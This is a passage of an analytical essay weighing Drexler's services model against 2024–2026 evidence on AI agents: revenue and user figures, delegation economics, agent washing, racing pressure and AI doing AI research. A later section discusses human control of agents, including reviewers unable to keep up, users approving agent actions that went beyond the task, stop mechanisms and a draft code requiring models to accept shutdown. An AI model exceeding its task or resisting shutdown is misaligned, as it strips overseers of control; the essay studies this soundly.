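A critic of Drexler could extrapolate from software repair, where engineers in 2024 had good reason to think fixed steps were better than autonomy, but results with a stronger model soon proved them wrong. Choosing goals may go the same way, but a test that can expose a bad patch can't expose a badly chosen goal. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is weak at choosing goals. He writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it solves extremely hard problems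 but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. If he is right, models have been getting better at carrying out tasks faster than they have been gaining the judgement an open-ended agent would need, which favours Drexler for now.

The evidence for the composition claim is weaker. Agentless was a modest example of what Drexler recommended, because engineers divided the job into phases they could inspect and replace one at a time. It led at first, but a less structured system then overtook it, roughly as Shah had predicted in 2019 for services in general. The Remote Labor Index suggests the same, since one general model does better than its predecessors in fields as different as architecture and audio. On ARC-AGI-3, models gained most from keeping their own reasoning unbroken, and on sequential planning they did worse when they divided their reasoning among several agents. These losses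 fit quite well with Ngo's doubt about how one service could pass its understanding to another.

Drexler can still cite the financial analysis tasks, where division of labour helped a great deal, and the critic in the freelance tests, which did roughly the independent checking he recommended. But the teams in these experiments were general models in different roles, not separately built specialists. If specialists made different mistakes from one another, the correlation ρ would be lower, and a team of them could gain more than a team of copies.

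## Measuring whether buyers prefer agents to assistants

Even if an agent does a job well, customers may prefer to do it themselves with an assistant's help. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to show people an answer by default and let them act on it, while Gwern expected customers to choose systems that act for them. Sales since 2024 can help decide between these forecasts. They are weaker evidence on Drexler's value claim, because he counted both assistants and task-focused agents as services. But they can show what sort of jobs people give to agents, and Drexler expected those jobs to be limited in scope.

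Launches and pilots are weak evidence of preference. A company can launch a product that nobody wants, and a customer can try one out of curiosity or because its board asked for an AI project. Stronger evidence would be customers who paid for an agent when a cheaper assistant was available, were still paying a year later, and gave the agent a growing share of their work. Companies announce revenue and user numbers far more readily than the share of customers who stay.

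User growth doesn't measure retention. If a product starts a month with 8 million weekly users, loses half of them and gains 6 million new ones, it ends the month with 10 million, and its owner can truthfully announce 25% growth.

### What a subscription pays for

One subscription often pays for both an assistant and an agent. ChatGPT's paid plans include Codex, and Claude's include Claude Code. If 100 people each pay $20 a month for such a plan, and 90 of them would have paid the same for the chatbot alone, the plan brings in $2,000 a month but the agent accounts for only $200 of it. Outsiders see only the total, and a company that wants investors to think of it as an agent company has a reason to credit the agent with more.

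Product mergers in 2026 made it harder to measure whether buyers prefer agents to assistants. In July, OpenAI folded the separate Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic told investors that in September it had begun merging its chat product with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can operate a computer, so that users can go from a simple question to a complex task in one conversation. The same person may then use one product as an assistant and, minutes later, as an agent.

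Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay for the tokens they use, which avoids the problem of the shared subscription. But their spending also depends on how efficiently the model works. Anthropic stated in the prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who ran the same tasks on the new model would spend about 40% less while being, if anything, more satisfied. The customer would have to run about two thirds more tasks to keep spending level (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). Conversely, an agent that wastes tokens makes demand look stronger than it is.

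### Coding agents

Programmers provide the best evidence that people will pay for an AI that acts. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion and more than doubled since the start of the year. By June, when the product was barely a year old, the figure was over $14 billion, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

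Figures for its rivals are less complete. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, from a firm that researches private companies, put Codex at $1 billion in January and Cursor, a code editor, at $2 billion around the same time. Cursor began by suggesting code as the programmer typed and later added an agent, so its revenue comes from both kinds of product. It also pays model developers, including Anthropic, for some of the models its customers use, so adding up the companies' revenues would count some money twice.

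OpenAI's announcements about Codex have mostly been about user numbers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in early June. The number had been under 1 million in February, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and started counting the two products' users together. By October the combined figure was over 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of a long report on Codex by the technology publication Every.

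| Date in 2026 | Claude Code, annualised revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over $2.5 billion | Under 1 million |
| End of March | Over $6 billion | |
| End of April | Over $10 billion | |
| June | Over $14 billion | Over 5 million |
| August | | 20 million, probably with ChatGPT Work |
| October | | Over 40 million, with ChatGPT Work |

The later user numbers deserve some suspicion. *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, points out that when OpenAI announced another million users almost daily in July, it did not define "active" or say how many were new to its agents. OpenAI was also giving away a lot of computing at the time, suspending a five-hour usage cap on its paid plans and resetting everyone's limits at each milestone. And because the Codex app had just become part of ChatGPT's desktop app, some of the new users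 may have been ChatGPT customers trying it in a program they already had.

Even taken at face value, 40 million is under 4% of the more than one billion people who use chat products, so assistants are far ahead by number of users. They are not clearly ahead by revenue. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet Huxiu's article put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter at $11.6 billion and OpenAI's at $6.7 billion. By these figures, Anthropic took in about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI with about a seventh of its reach among Americans.

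Some of this difference comes from selling to businesses instead of consumers, and businesses buy chatbots too. Claude Code's revenue is a better measure of what agents contribute. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, and in August International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026) reported the higher figure. Claude Code's annual rate of $14 billion in June was therefore roughly 20% to 30% of the total. Most of the rest came from selling access to models, which customers build into agents, workflows and chatbots, and nobody outside those companies can say in what proportions.

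High sales are weaker evidence that buyers prefer a product if the seller loses money on each sale, since customers might not pay the full cost. This was a reasonable objection in early 2025. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic then earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, with the cost of training new models included. Customers as a group were therefore paying well above the cost of the computing, but the figure covers the whole company, so heavy users of Claude Code on a flat monthly fee may still have cost more than they paid.

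Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called this not good by the company's own standards and blamed models that users liked less than rival models, and possibly seasonal effects. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company returned to an operating loss. One tracking firm, quoted by Huxiu, reported that Claude Code grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew 20.8%. If those rates lasted a year, Claude Code would nearly double and Codex would grow almost twelvefold.

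Programmers seem to have been choosing between agents in these months, or using several, and there is no sign in the figures of a return to plain chat. This strongly supports Gwern against Karnofsky in one profession. The developers who held tasks back from METR's second trial also preferred AI, though not specifically agents.

### Errands and office work

Agents for personal errands have had much less success. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent after six months. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport reported in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. It began to withdraw the browser nine months later, on the day it folded the Codex app into ChatGPT.

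A merger doesn't prove that a product failed. OpenAI ended the separate Codex app while Codex's user numbers were climbing steeply, because it wanted all its agents in one place. The withdrawal of Atlas is a stronger sign of weak demand, since OpenAI would have had little reason to drop it so quickly if many people had switched browsers to use it. But OpenAI was simplifying its whole product range at the time, so the withdrawal doesn't show how many people wanted an agent in their browser.

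Computer use itself survived, mostly as a feature of agents sold for work. Anthropic's Cowork, released in an early version in January 2026, reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Anthropic told investors that adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. That comparison is not very informative, because Claude Code began as an experiment for programmers willing to work in a terminal, whereas Cowork could draw on all of Anthropic's existing customers. But Rijo reports that, according to the prospectus, employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude's Enterprise plan for work other than coding.

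OpenAI reported that in June about 20% of Codex users, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. The knowledge workers mainly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. The fastest-growing uses were data analysis, research and creating documents, and users increasingly ran several tasks at once.

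This is the sales evidence that bears most directly on the value claim. OpenAI markets Codex as a general agent, and its customers use it for work that ends with a finished document. They could also give it an open-ended role, such as finding new business for the company, and some probably do. But the popular uses are close to what Drexler described in 2019, when he expected people to want many particular things done. OpenAI's categories come from its own analysis, and they are too broad to show whether a spreadsheet was a one-off request or one product of an agent that runs all year.

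### Adoption by companies

A company's large payments are better evidence of its preferences than its statements of intent. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that 11,900 businesses were each worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. Few companies spend that much on a trial. But the count covers spending on everything Anthropic sells, including model access for customers' own chatbots, not only agents.

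*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them changed supplier, revenue would fall sharply even if thousands of smaller firms wanted agents as much as before. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies, so a little of the demand is for uses it prohibits.

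Surveys reach companies that spend less, but they depend on what respondents think an agent is. For *The state of AI in 2025*, McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries online in June and July 2025. It found that 23% said their organisation was scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had begun to experiment with agents. In any single business function, such as marketing or IT, at most 10% reported scaling one up. A respondent could be counted in the 23% if one department of a large company had expanded one agent. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains if executives believe their competitors are ahead.

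The most quoted figure on agent project failures is a forecast. In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. With the forecast, Gartner published a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people who attended one of its webinars, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested cautiously. Most of the others were waiting or unsure. People who attend a webinar on a new technology are presumably more interested in it than the average manager.

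Both surveys predate the growth of 2026, and neither measures whether buyers prefer assistants. A company that cancels an agent project may go back to a chatbot, but it may also buy a better agent or replace the project with a workflow. The study by Pan and colleagues doesn't measure this preference either, because they examined systems that had already reached production or a pilot and didn't interview teams that had given up.

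Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with agents, and that it is still unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Companies might hold back from using agents because of these problems, which grow with the agent's freedom. A company that uses an assistant largely avoids them because an employee sends the email or signs the contract. Anthropic nevertheless wants millions of autonomous collaborators to handle assignments that last for weeks. Its revenue so far is weak evidence of demand for such assignments, since the typical Claude Code turn in early 2026 lasted less than a minute.

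### Delegating a task or working on it together

People's preferences also show in how they divide work with a model that can act as either an agent or an assistant. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into two main groups. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input, or only passes results back to Claude. In augmentation, the user and Claude work together, for example when they revise a draft or Claude explains something the user wants to learn.

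Automation made up 43% of conversations in the first report, from early 2025. It rose to 49% in a sample from August 2025, slightly ahead of augmentation at 47%. By November automation had fallen to 45%, and augmentation was at 52%. Where companies called Claude from their own software, 77% of use in the August sample was automation. This isn't surprising, because many such programs involve no person for Claude to collaborate with.

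The reversal in November might mean that people had tried delegation and liked it less than they expected, or that they had moved it elsewhere. If 49 out of 100 chat conversations are delegated tasks and users move 10 of those tasks to Claude Code, the share of delegation in chat falls to 39 out of 90, or about 43%, although people are delegating as much as before. Claude Code was growing fast in late 2025, so the second explanation is quite plausible, but the conversation data alone can't confirm it.

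Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often. Users may come to prefer autonomy as they gain experience, while still monitoring the agent. Alternatively, users who disliked giving up approvals may have stopped using the product, which would produce the same shift in the average even if nobody changed their mind. Following the same users from their first session onward would distinguish the two explanations.

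OpenAI has offered its own staff as an example of the shift from chat to agents. In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, Constantin (2026) reported that use by people who aren't developers had grown 137-fold, and noted that OpenAI supplied all the figures. A rise that large mostly means that use started close to zero. OpenAI's employees also get the product free from an employer with a strong interest in its success, so their habits are weak evidence of what paying customers would choose. Their use does show that people outside engineering can find enough work for an agent.

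### Whether agents "joined the workforce"

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In an article published a year later, Newport argues that this didn't happen. He writes that no equivalent of Claude Code or Codex appeared for other kinds of work, that products such as ChatGPT agent fell far short of taking over major parts of people's jobs, and that nobody knows how to build the digital employees the industry had promised.

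Newport is right about ChatGPT agent, but he dates the strongest counterexample, coding agents, to before 2025, the year he is judging. He describes Claude Code and Codex as having become adept at programming in "previous years", although Claude Code and the cloud version of Codex both came out during 2025. Agents became part of at least one profession's work that year, programming. Claude Code's annualized revenue more than doubled between the start of 2026 and February, when it passed $2.5 billion, so it was probably already around $1 billion by the end of 2025.

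His point about other kinds of work was already weakening when he made it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Among the Agents* (2026), a post by a policy writer, lists what the writer had done in the previous month, including automating invoices, simulating water systems, gathering and analysing every proposed state law on AI, and building a model to predict American corn yields. The writer still insisted on personally reading a bill before writing about it. This is one enthusiast's account, and coding agents probably did the work. It suggests that people first used Claude Code itself for other kinds of work, before there were equivalents designed for that work. Five months later a million knowledge workers were using Codex, which is better evidence for the same point, and by the autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling agents designed for office work.

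The 2026 data don't overturn Newport's argument about digital employees. An employer who pays under $75 a month for a person's use of Claude is buying something closer to a software subscription than to a colleague, and probably spends more on a few hours of that person's wages. Even the best agent still falls short on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which also fits Newport's argument. Altman's forecast has come closest to true in programming, where the customer still usually decides what to build and the agent does a larger part of the building.

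## Separating capability from fashion and competitive pressure

Customers paid for coding agents and largely ignored agents for errands, but that doesn't explain why almost every AI company began selling agents at about the same time. Models may have become good enough that handing them a job saved people work. Companies may have followed a fashion, calling their products agents because investors and customers liked the word. Or they may have released agents before they thought it safe, under competitive pressure, because they expected their rivals to do the same.

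If people buy agents because agents save them work, sales are evidence of what they value. If companies relabel old products, a list of launches exaggerates how far the industry has moved. Strong competitive pressure would be the most awkward of these explanations for Drexler, since it could lead companies to build open-ended agents that add little value, or to let AI make decisions that managers would rather make themselves.

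| Explanation | Where agents should spread | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | First in work whose results people can check cheaply | Customers keep paying and delegate larger jobs |
| Fashion | Wherever the label helps to sell something | Relabelled products, and pilots that nobody renews |
| Competitive pressure | Wherever a rival has already released an agent | Companies release agents they consider unready |

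Capability and competitive pressure can both explain a release, since a company may race to release a product that works well. Continued use is weaker evidence of capability than it seems. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so people can keep using a tool that makes them slower. A better test is whether agents spread first in the work where delegation should be worthwhile.

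### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes. To delegate it, the person spends *s* minutes specifying the job and *r* minutes reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails the person does the whole task by hand. Delegating then costs an average of

*s* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*T*

minutes, which is less than *T* when

*p* > (*s* + *r*)/*T*.

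If a bug takes a programmer 60 minutes to fix, and specifying the fix and reviewing it take 15, delegating saves time as long as the agent succeeds in more than 25% of attempts. Buying a pair of shoes online might take 10 minutes, and if describing the shoes and checking the agent's choice take 8, the agent has to succeed in more than 80%. Much of the work of shopping is deciding what one wants, which the user still has to do.

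An agent can also do harm. If there is a chance *q* of damage that takes *D* minutes to put right, the threshold rises to (*s* + *r* + *qD*)/*T*. A 2% chance of damage that takes 1,000 minutes to repair, or about two working days, adds an average of 20 minutes per task. This raises the programmer's threshold from 25% to about 58%. The shopper's would be 280%, so even an agent that always bought the right shoes would not be worth using. Without the risk of damage, such an agent would save the shopper only 2 minutes, and a 0.2% chance of the same damage would cancel that saving.

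Programming has several advantages in this calculation. Automated tests shorten the review, and programmers often write tickets anyway, so specifying the job takes little extra work. They can also return the code to an earlier version, which limits the damage from a mistake, at least while the agent stays in a sandbox. A shopper can reduce the risk by approving each order, but approval takes time, and delegating the purchase saves hardly any.

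A rough version of the calculation also gives a date. The simplest form of METR's curve puts the success rate at *H*/(*H* + *T*), where *H* is the agent's time horizon and *T* is the task length. For the 60-minute task, this reaches 25% when *H* is 20 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, which gives 50%. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it passed 20 minutes about 11 months earlier, in the spring of 2024, around the time Devin appeared. The match is partly luck, because the 15 minutes are invented and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Still, coding agents appeared about when the capability explanation implies they should have.

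The calculation leaves out the price of the agent. If the programmer's time is worth a dollar a minute, a $5 run raises the first threshold from 25% to 33%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices failures. If the agent fails one time in five and the reviewer misses one failure in ten, 2% of jobs end with an undetected fault, and these faults may be the source of the damage. But people can do something else while an agent works, and some delegate jobs they couldn't do themselves. For an office worker who can't program, *T* is the time it would take to learn or to find a programmer, so the threshold is very low, though that person may be unable to review the code.

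Delegation also saves more time when people can reuse their instructions. Suppose the shopper spends 5 of the 8 minutes on the description and 3 on the check. If one description serves for ten similar purchases, it takes half a minute per purchase, and the threshold falls from 80% to 35%. People therefore have a reason to move from single errands to standing arrangements even without competitive pressure. Gwern's argument about the time lost waiting for people also supports this move, because once the description takes little time, the check takes up most of what remains. A standing arrangement can still be a service if its scope and budget are limited, but it is closer to the open-ended role that Drexler thought people would not need.

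### Relabelled products and the forecasts for 2025

Companies called many products "agents" in 2025 because the label was fashionable. Gartner (2025) described "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand chatbots, assistants and older office-automation software as agents without adding much ability to act. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones, which is at most about 6.5% if "thousands" means at least 2,000. Gartner gave no criteria for the count, so the exact number deserves little weight.

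Anushree Verma, a senior analyst at Gartner, said many tasks advertised as suited to agents don't need them. Gartner advised using agents for work that requires decisions, ordinary automation for routine sequences, and assistants for looking things up. Schluntz and Zhang gave developers similar advice, although their company sells agents.

Agent washing makes the industry's move away from simple services look larger than it was, because a chatbot relabelled as an agent is still the same service. It also makes failed agent projects hard to interpret. If a company cancels a chatbot that a vendor sold as an agent, the cancellation is not evidence about agents. Many of the projects that Gartner expected companies to abandon by the end of 2027 may be of this kind.

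Executives' forecasts for 2025 also went well beyond what their products could do. Besides Altman's remark about agents joining the workforce, Newport collected a forecast from Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, that ChatGPT would start doing things for people in the real world that year, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, predicted an imminent "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

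Weil's example was booking a hotel, the kind of task where delegation helps least. It takes a few minutes, depends on the traveller's tastes and can cost money if it goes wrong. The agents that did well in 2025 were for programming. Executives who believed their own forecasts may have generalised too quickly from coding, as Newport suggests the industry did. They also had products to sell, and a forecast that attracts customers or investors can benefit a company even if it proves wrong.

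Some predictions of failure were no better. Newport quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that language models would never deliver what companies had promised for agents. Agents are still far from replacing most workers, but "never" looks hard to defend for programming, where customers already pay for agents on a large scale. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious, saying that the industry had been overpredicting and that "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate description than a single year. Events since then fit his view better than Benioff's or Marcus's.

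Fashion therefore explains many of the labels and some of the pilots, but not the steady growth of coding agents or their success in the kind of work that should be worth delegating according to the calculation.

### What developers said about racing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the speed of AI development. They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao added in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

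These people are well placed to know about the pressure, and several can influence how their company responds to it. But they were writing about developing new models, which bears only indirectly on why companies sell coding agents.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, the day Amodei published an essay calling for one. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

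Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can also compete on safety. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. His argument therefore gives Anthropic a reason to try to stay in the lead even while it asks everyone to slow down.

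Anthropic's waiting period is a more concrete sign of the pressure. Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors. Amodei called the wait a first small step and said the company might lengthen it.

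Critics doubted that waits of this length would do much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

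According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has nevertheless postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the postponement, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

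Companies are keeping such models back, so competition does not force them to release whatever they have. The pressure seems strong enough to shorten a precaution from two or three months to two weeks, but not to stop a leading company from taking precautions at all. A company that was behind might find even a short delay harder to justify.

### Whether the calls for rules serve incumbents

Some critics think the leading companies talk about racing because they want rules that would protect them from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen reported his argument that its requirements are fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb but the makers of many small, custom models cannot. If audits cost $20 million a year, for example, they would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's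 annual revenue at the rate reported in August, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million.

The objection depends on whom the law covers. Amodei was proposing legislation for frontier AI, and a threshold based on capability or computing power could exempt most small models. But exemptions are also risky because, as safety advocates have long pointed out, people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

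Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the laboratories in September that they were free to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that liability should take the place of an approval regime. This partly answers the problem in the employees' statement, because liability applies to a company's rivals as well. But it makes companies pay only after the damage, so it suits faulty software better than the loss of control over AI that the signatories feared. Sacks thinks that fear is exaggerated, and said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that it was "becoming a panic".

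Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar charge from the opposite direction, as someone who wants stricter regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observed that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and had not been worried enough to postpone its stock market listing. He also doubted that evaluators working inside a laboratory could stay independent. Bank supervisors have authority because the government requires their presence. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay, he argued, will eventually apply for a job there.

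By November Amodei had met part of this objection. He wanted the law to require the evaluators, and suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training or release. But Anthropic already had in-house evaluators, so the law would still cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

An incumbent seeking protection and a company that honestly feared a race could both ask for this law. Costly steps that a company takes alone, such as Anthropic's postponement, are better evidence of its motives. But even a company acting out of self-interest can describe the pressure accurately, because companies that want to limit competition are usually under pressure from it.

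### Which decisions companies hand over

If competition made companies hand strategic decisions to AI, the human-authority claim would be wrong. Drexler called the arguments that competition would do this "surprisingly weak". In section 24 of his report, he says people can take part in AI research, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it so that they can step in. He argues that taking part can delay the work but guiding and monitoring need not, so people can stop taking part and still keep control. These three roles also fit companies that use agents.

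Companies have handed much of the work itself to agents. In Claude Code sessions, Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry out a job, while people still make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that agents at the company now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Even this bold forecast was about routine decisions, which Drexler also expected people to give up when AI became faster or better at them.

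People still make the larger choices. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei described when Anthropic would train its next model, what it would release and how long it would wait as decisions made by the company's leaders. There is no public sign that any big AI company has given such choices to a model, and several leaders have argued against doing so. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

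Drexler expected leaders to keep their authority as long as they lacked high confidence that AI would choose as people would. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further, warning in a memo that VandeHei and Allen quote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On their view, greater trust in a system's aims would not justify giving up control.

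Microsoft has tried to build the principle into its products. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the company published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. So far, the draft shows only what the company intends. A stronger test would be whether Microsoft keeps the code if obeying it makes its agents less useful than a rival's.

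In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the same idea to customers. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reported his argument that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. However, a few of the autonomous products in the AI Agent Index had no documented stop option.

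The ability to stop an agent helps only if someone notices that it needs stopping. Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may not keep up with agents, and participants in the experiment on permission prompts approved many actions that went beyond the task. People can thus keep the formal right to decide while exercising less and less judgement. This is a bigger problem for routine approvals than for company strategy, which leaders still have time to consider.

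Competition has weakened human authority in a way that section 27 doesn't discuss. Drexler asked whether it would push people to give strategic decisions to AI, and so far it has not. But the pace of development is a strategic decision, and the people who formally make it for their companies say they can't safely make it alone. Drexler also expected people to guide and monitor fast AI research without slowing it, whereas Amodei wants compulsory waits to give them time for this. If Amodei is right, a company whose leaders insist on proper oversight will move somewhat more slowly than one whose leaders don't, which gives companies an incentive to give up control in practice, even if no manager ever hands a decision to a machine.

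## Agents that do AI research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which is partly why companies find it hard to slow that research down. Drexler expected this automation, and his value claim depends on it. The main reason to want a self-improving agent is that it could acquire whatever ability its owner needed next. If development services can build a system for any new job on request, people already have that benefit, and the agent adds mostly risk. But if only a self-improving agent could do AI research well, every laboratory would need one to keep up, and the value claim would be wrong.

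Drexler's argument that AI can take over research bit by bit doesn't depend on what kind of system does the work, but he had in mind programs like his examples from 2017. These searched for better training settings, training algorithms and network designs, each within a range of options that a person had defined. He thought research tasks such as designing a chip or a benchmark were loosely coupled and that none of them required universal competence. He saw agents as among the products of this research, not "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

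### How much code Claude writes

According to Anthropic's published figures, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before Claude Code was released in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. According to Infobae's account of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

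Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The later figures need more caution. If Claude wrote 90% of the code and output was 45 times as high, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times as much code as an engineer wrote in 2024. Engineers could not have written that much more by hand, so either Claude's share was well above 90% or other software generated much of the rest. Anthropic had said that the lines not credited to Claude in its May count included automatically generated code.

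More code does not necessarily mean more research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what would follow if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His model assumes that this other work took a fraction *h* of an engineer's time in 2024, and that each useful piece of code still needs as much of it as before. By Amdahl's law, useful output can then increase by at most a factor of 1/*h*, however fast coding becomes. A 45-fold increase would require *h* to have been under 1/45, or about 11 minutes of an eight-hour day. Under this model, most of the extra code must either need little thought or be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken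 a person four years.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier staff survey in a February risk report to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

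Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that research staff would only have to work about five times as fast. By that estimate, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace.

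### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

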